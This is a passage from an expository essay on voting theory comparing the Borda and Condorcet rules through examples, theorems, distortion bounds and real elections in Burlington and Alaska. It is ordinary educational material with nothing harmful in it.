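With the true rankings, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. When voter 3 moves A to the bottom, C beats A by 3 to 2, B still beats C, and A still beats B. The Borda count then gives A 5 points, B 6 and C 4, so B, voter 3's favourite, wins.

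In some settings, majority rule has the advantage that nobody gains by lying. In the village, the 49 can't stop A from winning under a Condorcet consistent rule, whatever they report, because A is the first choice of a majority. When preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median favourite also gives nobody a reason to lie. In the earlier example, where the favourite pool fees are £1, £2, £3, £6 and £9, the person who wants £9 can't raise the median by asking for more. If utility falls with the square of the distance from a person's favourite, the average fee, £4.20, gives the largest utility sum. But if the council computes this average from people's reports, the person who wants £9 can get it by claiming to want £33.

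### Charging people for their influence

The American economists Edward Clarke, in 1971, and Theodore Groves, in 1973, showed how payments can make it in each person's interest to report their preferences honestly. Each person reports how much each option is worth to them in pounds, and the group picks the option with the largest total. Each person then pays the amount by which their presence makes the others worse off, according to the others' reports.

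Suppose having site A instead of B is worth £50 to Ann, while having B instead of A is worth £30 to Bob and £40 to Cara. B wins by £70 to £50. Without Bob, A would have won by £50 to £40, so Bob pays the difference of £10. Without Cara, A would have won by £50 to £30, so she pays £20. Ann pays nothing, because the result would be the same without her.

Bob can't reduce his payment by reporting a smaller amount, because the payment depends only on what the others report. If he reports less than £10, A wins, and he loses something worth £30 to save £10. Ann could get A by claiming it is worth £80 to her, but she would then have to pay £70 for something worth £50. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out this scheme, because the theorem assumes that people may have any preferences. Here, everyone prefers more money to less, and how much they pay doesn't change what a site is worth to them.

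The £30 that Bob and Cara pay can't simply go back to the three of them. If Ann's refund depended on how much the others paid, for instance, she could increase it by changing her report. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed later in the 1970s that no scheme of this kind can always choose the largest total, make honest reporting everyone's best choice and keep all the money in the group.

The scheme is also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose A is really worth £100 to Ann, so that it should win. If Bob and Cara each claim that B is worth £101, B wins and neither pays anything, because either claim alone would have beaten Ann's.

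The scheme also measures gains in pounds, and rich people can offer more pounds for the same gain in utility. In Profile 2, each of the 51 might pay only £20 to have the pool at A rather than B, because they have little money. The car owners might each pay £25 to have it at B, although they would gain much less utility. B then wins by £1,225 to £1,020. To correct for this, the council would have to decide how much a pound is worth to each group, which is another interpersonal comparison.

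## The costs of always choosing the majority winner, 1974 to 2026

A council that can't find out what each site is worth to each villager has to work from rankings. Condorcet consistency, which requires a rule to choose an option that beats every other, seems modest. But in the 1970s and 1980s, economists found that it conflicts with two requirements that seem just as modest, one about groups that merge and the other about voters who stay at home.

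### Two groups that agree

If two districts use the same Condorcet consistent voting rule and both choose site A, A may still lose when they pool their ballots and count again under that rule.

| Ranking | District 1 | District 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

District 1 has a majority cycle in which each site loses one contest by 4 to 2. Condorcet consistency allows any choice there, so suppose the rule chooses A. In District 2, A beats C by 2 to 1 and B by 3 to 0, so the rule must choose A. But when the two districts are combined, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so the rule must choose C.

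If the rule chooses B or C in District 1, we can relabel the sites in District 2 and get the same failure. Declaring a three-way tie in District 1 doesn't help, because if A ties in one district and clearly wins the other, A should win overall.

Points systems such as Borda's pass this test because merging groups of voters just adds their points totals together. In 1974 Peyton Young used the merging condition to single out Borda's rule. A year later he proved more generally that, among rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, only points systems always pass, though some use further points systems to break ties. Condorcet's own 81 ballots show that no points system always elects the Condorcet winner, so no Condorcet consistent rule always passes the test.

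A defender of Condorcet can answer that choosing A in District 1 meant overriding a 4 to 2 majority for C over A. When the ballots are pooled, that majority counts again and outweighs District 2's 2 to 1 preference for A. A weaker condition, which Maskin calls ranking consistency, requires the merged group to keep the same top option only when the groups arrive at the same complete ranking. Many Condorcet consistent methods satisfy it, including the maximum likelihood method that Young reconstructed from Condorcet's *Essai*.

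### Voters who do better at home

In 1988 the French economist Hervé Moulin proved that with four or more options, every Condorcet consistent rule that names a single winner sometimes gives voters a reason not to vote. One such rule is minimax, which chooses the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is the narrowest. Suppose 15 people vote on four sites:

- 3 rank them A, D, B, C.
- 3 rank them A, D, C, B.
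- 5 rank them D, B, C, A.
- 4 rank them B, C, A, D.

Then four more people arrive, who all rank the sites C, A, B, D.

| Contest | 15 voters | 19 voters |
|---|---|---|
| A against D | 10–5 | 14–5 |
| B against A | 9–6 | 9–10 |
| C against A | 9–6 | 13–6 |
| B against C | 12–3 | 12–7 |
| D against B | 11–4 | 11–8 |
| D against C | 11–4 | 11–8 |

With 15 voters, A's worst defeat is by 3 votes and every other site's is larger, so minimax chooses A. With 19 voters, A loses to C by 7 votes, while B's worst defeat is by 3, so minimax chooses B. The four additional voters prefer A to B, so they would have gotten a better result by not voting.

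Changing the rule doesn't help. Suppose that under some Condorcet consistent rule, nobody ever gets a worse result by voting. With the original 15 voters, the rule can't choose D. If it did, four more voters who rank D first and A second could join, and D would have to remain the winner, because any other result would be worse for the newcomers. But A would then beat every rival by 10 to 9, so the rule would have to choose A. By the same reasoning, adding six voters who rank B first and D second rules out B, and adding six who rank C first and D second rules out C. The rule must therefore choose A for the original 15 voters.

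If joining must never give voters a worse result, the rule cannot choose A with 19 voters, because adding six people who rank A first and C second would make C beat every rival. It cannot choose C either, because adding four people who rank C first and B second would make B beat every rival. The rule has to choose B or D, and the four latecomers among the 19 prefer A to both.

This argument uses at most 25 voters. Felix Brandt, Christian Geist and Dominik Peters later used a computer search to show that 12 are enough. With only three options, minimax avoids the problem if it breaks ties in a fixed order. Points systems avoid it with any number of options, since a new ballot always gives an option at least as many points as any option the voter likes less.

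### How often majorities cycle

Both failures require some profile with no Condorcet winner. If A is the Condorcet winner in two separate groups, it beats every rival in both, so it also beats every rival when the groups merge. Similarly, suppose A is the Condorcet winner without the absent voters, and they prefer A to B. Their votes can only increase A's lead over B, so B can't become the Condorcet winner when they turn up. How much these failures matter therefore depends mainly on how often cycles occur.

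For three voters and three options there are 6³ = 216 profiles, and 12 of them produce a majority cycle. If all profiles were equally likely, cycles would occur 5.6% of the time. The rate would rise to about 8.8% in very large electorates, and further with more options. Simulations that give voters' preferences more structure produce fewer cycles. In *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018), fewer than 2.5% of 600,000 simulated elections had one.

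Cycles are rarer still in public elections. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) collected 182 American elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. They report that an earlier analysis of 147 of these found one without a Condorcet winner. The rate would be lower if it included elections that somebody won outright, because a candidate whom most voters rank first can't be part of a cycle.

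But cycles do happen. *Stable Voting* (2021) gives one example, from the 2007 council election in Glasgow's Govan ward. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes another cycle, among three candidates for a school board in California. The Oakland race was close, with 9,977 first choices for one candidate and 8,176 and 8,147 for the others.

These figures are reassuring for elections with a few serious candidates whom voters can place roughly from left to right. They are much less informative about decisions with more dimensions, such as dividing a budget.

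Borda's and Condorcet's rules also usually agree in practice. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) found that five versions of Borda's rule, tested on real ballots, failed to choose the Condorcet winner at rates between 2.6% and 5.5%.

### Burlington and Alaska

Most places that use ranked ballots use instant-runoff voting, which follows neither rule. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfers that candidate's ballots to the next choice on each, and repeats until somebody has a majority of the remaining votes. In two American elections, this method eliminated the Condorcet winner.

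One was the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (2021) gives the totals. The other was the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives, which Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) analyzed using the ballot data in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*.

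| | Burlington, 2009 | Alaska, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First choices, last three candidates | Wright 3,297; Kiss 2,982; Montroll 2,554 | Peltola 75,799; Palin 58,973; Begich 53,810 |
| Final round | Kiss 4,314; Wright 4,064 | Peltola 91,266; Palin 86,026 |
| Eliminated candidate against the winner | Montroll 4,067; Kiss 3,477 | Begich 87,859; Peltola 79,451 |
| Eliminated candidate against the runner-up | Montroll 4,597; Wright 3,668 | Begich 101,217; Palin 63,618 |

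Few voters ranked Andy Montroll or Nick Begich first, but many ranked them second. Begich and Sarah Palin were both Republicans, and Begich was the second choice of most Palin voters who ranked anyone else. But those second choices were never counted, because Begich was eliminated before Palin. Burlington's voters repealed instant-runoff voting after Montroll lost there.

The Alaska election shows that under instant-runoff voting, people can also get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. The Democrat Mary Peltola won, but Graham-Squire and McCune point out that if 6,000 of the people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had not voted, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola.

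Borda's rule picks the same winners as Condorcet's in these two elections, so they don't favour Condorcet's rule over Borda's, though its advocates often cite them. Adding up each candidate's votes across the head-to-head contests, as we did for the village, gives Begich 189,076, Peltola 170,717 and Palin 149,644. In Burlington, Montroll comes first with 8,664, ahead of Bob Kiss with 7,791 and Kurt Wright with 7,732. Both elections went wrong because candidates were eliminated by first choices alone.

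But Borda's rule would have been easy to manipulate in Burlington. Montroll beats Kiss by 26,194 points to 23,427 under one of the five versions in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations*. Kiss would have won under that version if 692 of the people who ranked Kiss first and Montroll second had left Montroll off their ballots.

A utilitarian can't tell from the ballots whether Begich should have won in Alaska. On those ballots, 87,859 voters preferred him to Peltola, about 11% more than preferred her to him. If her supporters had, on average, over 11% more at stake than his, electing her produced a larger sum of utilities than electing him would have.

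Peltola ran again in November 2026, this time for the US Senate, and the result raises no such dispute between majority rules. She received 144,486 first choices against 131,965 for the Republican senator, Dan Sullivan, according to *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026). The Nome Nugget's *Alaska certifies midterm election, Sullivan concedes Senate race* gives her share as 50.14%, with 45.78% for the senator, 2.12% for another Republican, and 1.65% for a second candidate named Dan Sullivan.

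More than half of the voters ranked Peltola first, so she beats every rival head-to-head whatever the other rankings were. This makes her the Condorcet winner, and instant-runoff voting elected her without eliminating anyone. Borda's rule could have chosen the senator, as it chooses B in the village, if enough of Peltola's voters ranked him second and enough of his voters ranked her last.

### Leaving a cycle to chance

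One way to resolve a majority cycle is to draw the winner at random, with odds that depend on the votes. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed such a method in 1965, and the American mathematician Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

A maximal lottery comes from a game for two players. Each secretly names an option, and the second player pays the first the majority margin of the first player's option over the second's. If the margin is negative, the first player pays instead. Players may choose at random. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that keeps a player from losing on average, whatever the opponent names. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the player should always name it, so the group chooses it with certainty.

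In the three-voter cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of one third. Suppose a player names A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. If the opponent names A, the player gains a third when she names C and loses a third when she names B, so to avoid losing on average she needs *c* to be at least *b*. Similarly, she needs *a* to be at least *c* if the opponent names B, and *b* to be at least *a* if the opponent names C. All three probabilities must therefore be one third.

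When the majorities differ in size, so do the options' probabilities. In Condorcet's example of 60 voters, A leads B by 6 votes, B leads C by 24 and C leads A by 10. In a three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the lead between the other two, so A gets 24/40, B gets 10/40 and C gets 6/40. Against an opponent who names A, the player loses by 6 votes a quarter of the time, by naming B, and wins by 10 votes 15% of the time, by naming C. The average loss and gain are both 1.5 votes, so they cancel. A has the highest probability because only C beats it, and C is a risky choice because it loses so heavily to B. Young's maximum likelihood method puts B first in this example, so the two ways of resolving a cycle can favor different options.

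Maximal lotteries also avoid the merging problem. In the example with two districts, District 1 now gives each site a one-third chance, while District 2 chooses A for certain. The merging condition doesn't apply because the districts make different choices. If two groups choose the same lottery, it never loses on average in either group, so it never does in the merged group.

In the no-show example, the 15 voters give A a 7/15 chance, B 5/15 and D 3/15. When the four latecomers join, the chances become 5/13 for A, 7/13 for B and 1/13 for C. If we draw once from each lottery, the latecomers prefer the new result 39% of the time and the old one 25% of the time. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Johannes Hofbauer proved in 2019 that, if people compare lotteries this way, nobody loses by voting.

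That guarantee doesn't extend to everyone's expected utility. A latecomer who liked C and A equally and thought B as bad as D would care only about the chance of getting A or C, which falls from 46.7% to 46.2% when he votes.

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2016), Brandl, Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig showed that, given equal treatment of voters and some technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only random method that meets two main conditions. One is the merging condition, applied to lotteries. The other concerns near-copies, options so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other. Adding near-copies of an option must not change the other options' chances, and the near-copies must divide their share according to how voters rank them against each other. No rule without chance can meet both conditions.

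A lottery's weakness is that people have to live with the result of the draw. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) gives an example of an election with six voters and six options in which each option loses to another by 5 to 1. A maximal lottery gives each option an equal chance, but whichever option is drawn, five of the six voters prefer the same alternative. People may accept such a result for a small prize, but probably not for a head of government. This matters less for systems that make the same kind of choice many times, and some developers now train language models towards maximal lotteries.

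Zilberstein and colleagues study a different solution, for groups that can choose several options at once, such as a shortlist for a job. They look for a set such that, for each option outside it, fewer than half the voters prefer that option to everything in the set. In the three-voter cycle, any two options form such a set. Other researchers recently proved that five options are always enough, and Zilberstein and colleagues found by computer that three are enough when there are fewer than nine options to choose from.

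### Which voters cancel out?

Donald Saari, an American mathematician, has made the most sustained modern case for Borda's rule. He looks for sets of voters whose preferences amount to a tie, removes them, and lets the remaining voters decide. Two voters who rank the options A, B, C and C, B, A disagree about every pair of options, so they cancel out. Saari argues that the three voters in a majority cycle also cancel out, because each option comes first once, second once and last once. Anyone who accepts both kinds of cancellation ends up with Borda's rule.

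Of the nine voters in the two districts, the six in District 1 form two complete cycles, so Saari would remove them all. A then wins, because the three voters in District 2 prefer A to C by 2 to 1. A also wins the Borda count of all nine ballots, with 11 points to 10 for C and 6 for B. But C beats both A and B head-to-head among all nine voters.

*Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements* quotes a 2000 SIAM News article, according to which everyone Saari asked agreed that a cycle should count as a tie. Supporters of Condorcet can agree when the three voters who produce the cycle are the whole electorate. But they hold that a group that ties on its own may properly change the result when it joins a larger one. Requiring that it make no difference is another use of the merging condition, which supporters of Condorcet have already given up.

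The philosopher Mathias Risse makes a related reply in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005). A cycle favors one option in every pair. Removing the six voters of District 1, for example, takes away four votes for C over A but only two for A over C. Two opposite rankings, by contrast, contribute one vote to each side of every pair, so they cancel under Condorcet's method too. Risse questions even this cancellation. If one voter ranks A last and another ranks C last, that might be a reason to choose B, and removing both ballots would discard that reason.

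Saari also objects that pairwise counts discard the information that voters have consistent rankings. The results in District 1 would be the same if four inconsistent voters each preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and two others had the reverse preferences. Risse thinks this is an objection to a rule that combines the winners of separate contests, but not to one that selects the ranking with the most pairwise votes. Saari replied to him in *Which is better* (2006).

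Risse thinks Condorcet's method and the alternative are both reasonable, and that neither side has an argument that should convert the other. He also warns against rejecting a rule because it sometimes gives an odd result, without asking whether its supporters have reason to find the result odd. This is a fair warning about the merging and no-show results. Someone who thinks majorities should decide has good reason to tolerate the merging failure, but the no-show result is harder to dismiss, since people who believe in majorities also want voters to turn out.

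If the aim is to find the largest sum of utilities, though, Saari's cancellation is harmless when each voter's utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, because the three voters in a cycle then give every option the same total. But with the unequal utilities we gave the three voters earlier, the totals differed, so removing those voters could change which option has the largest sum.

Pairwise voting counts each of a voter's preferences as one vote, whether it is between first and second or between first and last. With three candidates, a voter's preferences can't all be equally strong, because the gap between first and last is the sum of the two smaller gaps. So a supporter of Condorcet's method can't defend it by treating all preferences as equally strong in utility. The better defence is that strength of preference shouldn't count, or that nobody can learn enough about it from a ballot.

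### Maskin's route back to Borda

Maskin, an economist at Harvard, thinks we can learn a little about strength of preference from a ballot. Suppose an observer knows how a voter ranks X, Y and Z but has no other information that distinguishes the options. If the voter ranks Z between X and Y, the utility gap between X and Y is the whole distance from the voter's top option to the bottom one, rather than only part of it. So the observer should expect a stronger preference between X and Y when Z is ranked between them than when it is ranked above or below both. Maskin shows that this is the only such inference the observer can make without knowing more about how utilities are distributed.

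Maskin therefore relaxes Arrow's independence condition just enough to allow it. Under modified independence, the collective ranking of X and Y may depend only on how each person ranks them and how many options each person places between them. In his 2025 paper, Maskin proved that Borda's rule is the only rule that works for every profile and satisfies this condition along with equal treatment of voters and options, positive responsiveness, ranking consistency and continuity.

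A special case shows where the points come from. Suppose voters use only the three rankings of a majority cycle: A, B, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. If a third of them have each ranking, A and B must tie, because otherwise the symmetry between the options would make the collective ranking a cycle too.

The first two rankings both put A immediately above B, so by modified independence it doesn't matter how many voters have one rather than the other. A and B therefore tie whenever two thirds of the voters prefer A to B, and by positive responsiveness A ranks above B only when more than two thirds do. A needs such a large majority because everyone who prefers B to A also places C between them, so each of those voters counts twice as much as a voter who prefers A to B.

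Maskin assumed a continuum of voters, so many that they can be described only as shares of the electorate. In *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extended his result to a finite number of voters by adding a condition that small changes in preferences shouldn't have too large an effect. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) found that with three candidates, some rules very different from Borda's satisfy modified independence and other sensible criteria. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that with more than three candidates, Borda's is the only rule that treats all voters alike and respects modified independence and unanimity.

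*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit 2020) weakens Arrow's condition in a way that doesn't lead to Borda. It lets other options overturn a majority's choice between two options only by making the majorities around that pair more cyclical. Together with five common conditions, this leads to a method that ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle and always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Under this condition, other options matter only for resolving cycles, whereas Maskin's weakened condition lets them provide evidence about strength of preference. Choosing between the two conditions therefore largely means deciding whether that evidence should count.

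The evidence is weakest when we know something about how the options are related. Suppose that site C in the village is the plot next to B, and slightly worse. Everyone would then rank C immediately below B, which gives the ballots we started with. Borda's rule chooses B only because C is on the ballot, although we learn nothing from C about how much anyone prefers B to A. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-copies as a well-known weakness of Borda's rule.

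Maskin also notes that his conditions don't directly compare people, yet the rule they lead to does. One voter who ranks X two places above Y exactly cancels two voters who rank Y one place above X. In the village, the rule therefore treats each of the 49 who prefer B to A as having twice as much at stake as each of the 51 who prefer A. In Profile 1 the 49 have ten times as much at stake, so the adjustment is in the right direction but too small. In Profile 2 they have less than a quarter as much, so giving everyone one vote would have been more accurate.

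## How much utility is lost when only rankings are known, 1984 to 2024

The village's two profiles show that any rule based on rankings can fail to choose the option with the largest sum of utilities. We can't use axioms to measure how far the winner falls short, because a rule either satisfies an axiom or violates it. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024), a paper on how AI developers combine people's judgements, describes another way of judging voting rules. We suppose voters have utilities that their ballots don't reveal, and compare the total utility they get from the winner with the total they could have got from the best option.

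### When majorities find the largest sum

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae considered a committee member who has to choose a voting rule before she knows what the committee will vote on. He assumed that each member is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, whatever the others think. Rae argued that simple majority rule gives her the best chance of getting her way, and Michael Taylor proved it the same year. On a committee of five, she gets her way 68.8% of the time if a proposal needs three votes to pass, 62.5% if it needs four and 53.1% if it needs all five.

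Majority rule between two options produces the largest utility sum whenever the average stake is the same on both sides, even if individual stakes differ. It fails to do so only if the ratio of the losers' average stake to the winners' is greater than the ratio of winners to losers. In a 51 to 49 vote, the losers' average stake has to be just over 4% higher, but in an 80 to 20 vote it has to be more than four times the winners'.

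With three or more options, a voter's stakes can't be equal for every pair, so how much utility a voting rule loses depends on how utilities are distributed.

### Simulated elections

Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, used computer simulations to estimate the utility lost under seven voting systems. He generated voters in two ways. In a "random society", each voter's utilities for the candidates are random numbers, unrelated to anyone else's. In a spatial model, voters and candidates are points, and voters prefer candidates closer to them.

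Merrill rated voting systems on two measures. Condorcet efficiency is how often a system elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Social-utility efficiency is the average utility sum of a system's winners, scaled so that choosing a candidate at random scores 0% and always choosing the candidate with the largest sum scores 100%. The two aims often conflict in a random society, where choosing the candidate with the largest sum elects the Condorcet winner only 78% of the time, according to a table from Merrill's 1988 book reprinted by the website Accurate Democracy.

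Robert Weber had used a similar utility scale in 1977, with each utility drawn at random between 0 and 1. Simulations of his model give these efficiencies:

| Candidates | Plurality (most first choices wins) | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 81% |
| 3 | 75% | 87% |
| 5 | 65% | 91% |
| 10 | 51% | 95% |

With two candidates, Borda's rule and plurality are both majority votes, so the missing 19% comes entirely from some voters having more at stake than others. As the number of candidates grows, Borda's rule uses more information from each ballot, while plurality still counts only first choices.

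Suppose instead that every voter's utilities run from 0 for the last choice to 1 for the first. A majority vote between two candidates scores 100%. With three candidates, assume a large electorate in which each voter's utility for the middle choice is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Plurality then scores about 82%, Black's procedure 93% and Borda's rule 95%. So under these assumptions, electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one scores only about two percentage points lower than Borda's rule.

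Surveys of real voters give similar results. Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, took "feeling thermometer" ratings of candidates from surveys of the American presidential elections of 1972 to 1984 and treated them as utilities. Condorcet voting and approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, produced winners with very similar average utility, and plurality did significantly worse. Averaging the ratings assumes that a rating of 70 means the same for everyone, which is another interpersonal comparison.

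Merrill's scale can also exaggerate differences, as Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* warns. In Profile 1, site A has 54% of the largest possible sum but scores −15% on this scale, because a randomly chosen site would have a slightly larger sum on average.

### The worst case

Average results depend on how the simulation generates voters. In *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) proposed a measure that doesn't depend on this. They were thinking of software agents, which usually have exact utilities but may have to vote by ranking the options.

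A rule's distortion is the highest total utility of any option divided by the total utility of the option the rule chooses, in the worst case over all profiles of rankings and all utilities that fit them. A perfect rule would have a distortion of 1.

Choosing A in Profile 1 gives a ratio of 94.9/51, or about 1.86, but other utilities that fit the same rankings give worse ratios. Without some limit on utilities, there is no worst ratio, even with two options. Suppose 51 people prefer X, 49 prefer Y, and the rule chooses X. If X is worth 0.01 to each of its supporters, Y is worth 1 to each of its supporters, and each option is worth 0 to the other side, the sums are 0.51 and 49, a ratio of about 96. If X is worth 0.0001 to each supporter, the ratio is about 9,600. Choosing Y doesn't help, because the rankings would be the same if Y's supporters were the ones who hardly cared.

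Researchers therefore usually assume that each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Changing the scale can change which option is safer. On the village's ballots, when utilities add up to 1, the worst ratios are 3.88 for A and 4.12 for B, because a voter may value all three sites equally and still have to rank them. If everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 instead, the worst ratios are 1.96 for A and 1.04 for B.

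The ratio also depends on where we set zero on the utility scale, although the utilitarian rule's choice does not. If we add 1 to every utility in Profile 1, B's lead over A stays the same, but the ratio falls from 1.86 to 1.29.

### Everyone's second choice

Borda's rule and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion even when each voter's utilities add up to 1. Suppose there are ten options and 90 voters in nine groups of ten. Each group has a different favourite, and everyone ranks the tenth option, J, second. J beats every rival by 80 to 10, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it also wins the Borda count. But if every voter values only their first choice, J has a total utility of zero, while every other option has a total of 10.

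A rule that chooses one of the favourites, say A, avoids this but can still do badly. Suppose A's ten supporters value all ten options equally, at 0.1 each, while the other 80 voters value their favourite and J at 0.5 each. The total utility is 1 for A and 41 for J. With *m* options, the same construction gives a ratio of J's total to A's of about *m*²/2.

*Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) reports that distortion grows at least on the order of *m*² under any rule that doesn't use chance, and that plurality voting does no worse than that. Plurality stays within this order because its winner is the favourite of at least 1/*m* of the voters, each of whom values it at 1/*m* or more. The winner's sum is therefore at least the number of voters divided by *m*², while no option's sum can exceed the number of voters.

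This is a poor argument for plurality voting. J is a reasonable choice unless people care only about their favourites, and in Weber's model with ten candidates, Borda's rule scores 95% and plurality scores 51%. The bounds are more useful as a warning about rankings. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that a ranking doesn't distinguish a strong preference from an arbitrary choice between two equally good options, though noisy choices can reveal some of the difference.

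A rule that chooses at random can reduce the worst-case ratio to order √*m*, but no further. Suppose 1,000 voters face 100 options, and ten groups of 100 voters each have a different favourite. Whatever odds the rule sets, at least one of these favourites has no more than a 10% chance of winning. If its supporters value only that option and everyone else values all 100 options equally, its total utility is 109 and every other option's is 9. The rule's expected total is then at most 19, so the ratio of the best total to the expected total is at least 5.7.

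The harmonic rule, which *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) uses, comes close to this limit. It gives an option 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on. Half the time it draws an option with odds proportional to the points, and otherwise it draws one with equal odds. When each voter's utilities add up to 1, a voter's third choice can't be worth more than 1/3 to them, so an option's points are never less than its utility sum. An option with a high utility sum therefore has many points and a good chance of winning.

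### When utility means closeness

*Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, by Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl, introduced a different assumption in 2015, that voters and options are points in some unknown space and the distance between a voter and an option measures how bad that option is for the voter. The aim is to choose the option with the smallest total distance from the voters, and distortion is now the chosen option's total divided by the smallest total. The distances can be of almost any kind, but they must satisfy the triangle inequality, so a direct route is never longer than a detour.

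This assumption limits how badly a majority can choose. Suppose at least half the voters prefer A to B, and let D be the distance between A and B. Each of A's supporters is at least D/2 from B, since any voter closer to B than that would be further from A. B's total distance from all voters is therefore at least D/2 times the number of A's supporters. Each of B's supporters is at most D further from A than from B, and there are no more of them than of A's supporters, so A's total exceeds B's by at most twice B's total. A's total is therefore at most three times B's. A Condorcet winner has the support of a majority against every alternative, so its total is at most three times the smallest.

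Without using chance, no rule can guarantee that the winner's total distance from the voters is less than three times the lowest possible. Suppose one voter prefers A, another prefers B, and the rule chooses A. If A's supporter is halfway between A and B and B's supporter is at B, A's total distance is three times B's. Choosing by coin toss would give an expected total of twice B's.

The two assumptions rank the rules very differently:

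| Rule | Each voter's utilities add up to 1 | Cost is distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | order *m*² | 2*m* − 1 |
| Borda | no limit | 2*m* − 1 |
| Copeland (most pairwise wins) | no limit | 5 |
| Best possible without chance | order *m*² | 3 |
| Best possible with chance | order √*m* | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

Borda's rule can choose a site that is much farther from people in total than another. Suppose there are ten sites, with 89 people living at site X and the other nine sites close together 2 km away. Another 11 people live halfway between X and the nine but rank X last, and everyone ranks Y first among the nine. Y wins the Borda count by 811 points to 801, although the total distance people must travel is about 189 km for Y and 11 km for X, or about 17 times as far.

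In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule that guarantees 3. Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe later found a simpler one, Plurality Veto. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points, and the last option with a point wins. In the village, this chooses A. Choosing a Condorcet winner also guarantees 3, so a rule that chooses one when it exists and uses Plurality Veto otherwise still guarantees 3.

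Rules that use only the share of voters who prefer each option in each pair can't quite match this without randomness. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) shows that the best possible distortion for such deterministic rules is between 3.18 and 3.83.

Among rules that use chance, choosing a random voter's favourite has a distortion slightly below 3. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) lowered the best known figure to 2.753 by combining maximal lotteries with another random rule. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) lowered it to 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. They credit the main ideas of the analysis to AI models, first GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. Their method extends the game behind maximal lotteries. In one version, the first player draws two options,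 the second names one, and a random voter picks a favourite from the three. Drawing a winner from the first player's best strategy guarantees a distortion of at most 7/3, and a more general version of the game gives 2.1248.

### What closeness rules out

The village's Profile 1 breaks the spatial assumption. If we treat each person's shortfall from a utility of 1 as a distance, the 51 are 0 from A and 0.1 from B, so A and B can be at most 0.1 apart. The 49 are 0 from B, so they should be at most 0.1 from A, but their shortfall for A is 1. The shortfalls add up to 49 for A and 5.1 for B, a ratio of 9.6, although A is the Condorcet winner.

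Under the spatial assumption, people who only slightly prefer A to B must be far from both, unless A and B are so close together that the choice matters little to anyone. The assumption therefore rules out cases where the majority would be happy with either option but the minority has a great deal to lose. These include David Pearce's example, in which four children get an extra toy and a fifth dies, and most of the cases that make people worry about majority rule.

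The assumption also settles how to compare people, since it treats a kilometre as equally bad for everyone. If distance matters much more to villagers who can't drive, we have to multiply their distances to reflect that, and the limit of 3 no longer holds.

Cai and colleagues defend the approach by saying the guarantee holds in every space that fits the rankings, so nobody has to believe in a particular one. That answers the objection that politics isn't really a line or a plane. But all these spaces satisfy the triangle inequality, which excludes Profile 1.

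We can't test the spatial assumption by looking at ballots either, because every profile of rankings fits some set of distances. We can put each voter at distance 1 from their first choice, 2 from their last, and somewhere in between from the rest. Any detour from a voter to an option goes through at least one other option and one other voter, so its length is at least 3, while the direct distance is at most 2. The assumption therefore restricts only the strength of preferences, which ballots don't record.

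So a council needs some other reason to think that the limit of 3 applies to its decision. When people mainly care about how far they have to travel, and travel is about equally hard for everyone, the limit is good evidence that a majority winner won't be disastrous. It isn't evidence of that when the decision is whether to close a clinic that most villagers never use and a few need to stay alive.

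## Systems that had to choose a rule, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, researchers have built several systems that decide for many people at once, and each team had to choose how to combine what those people wanted. The teams mostly chose for practical reasons, such as how fast a car has to react or how many options there are.

### Whom should a car spare?

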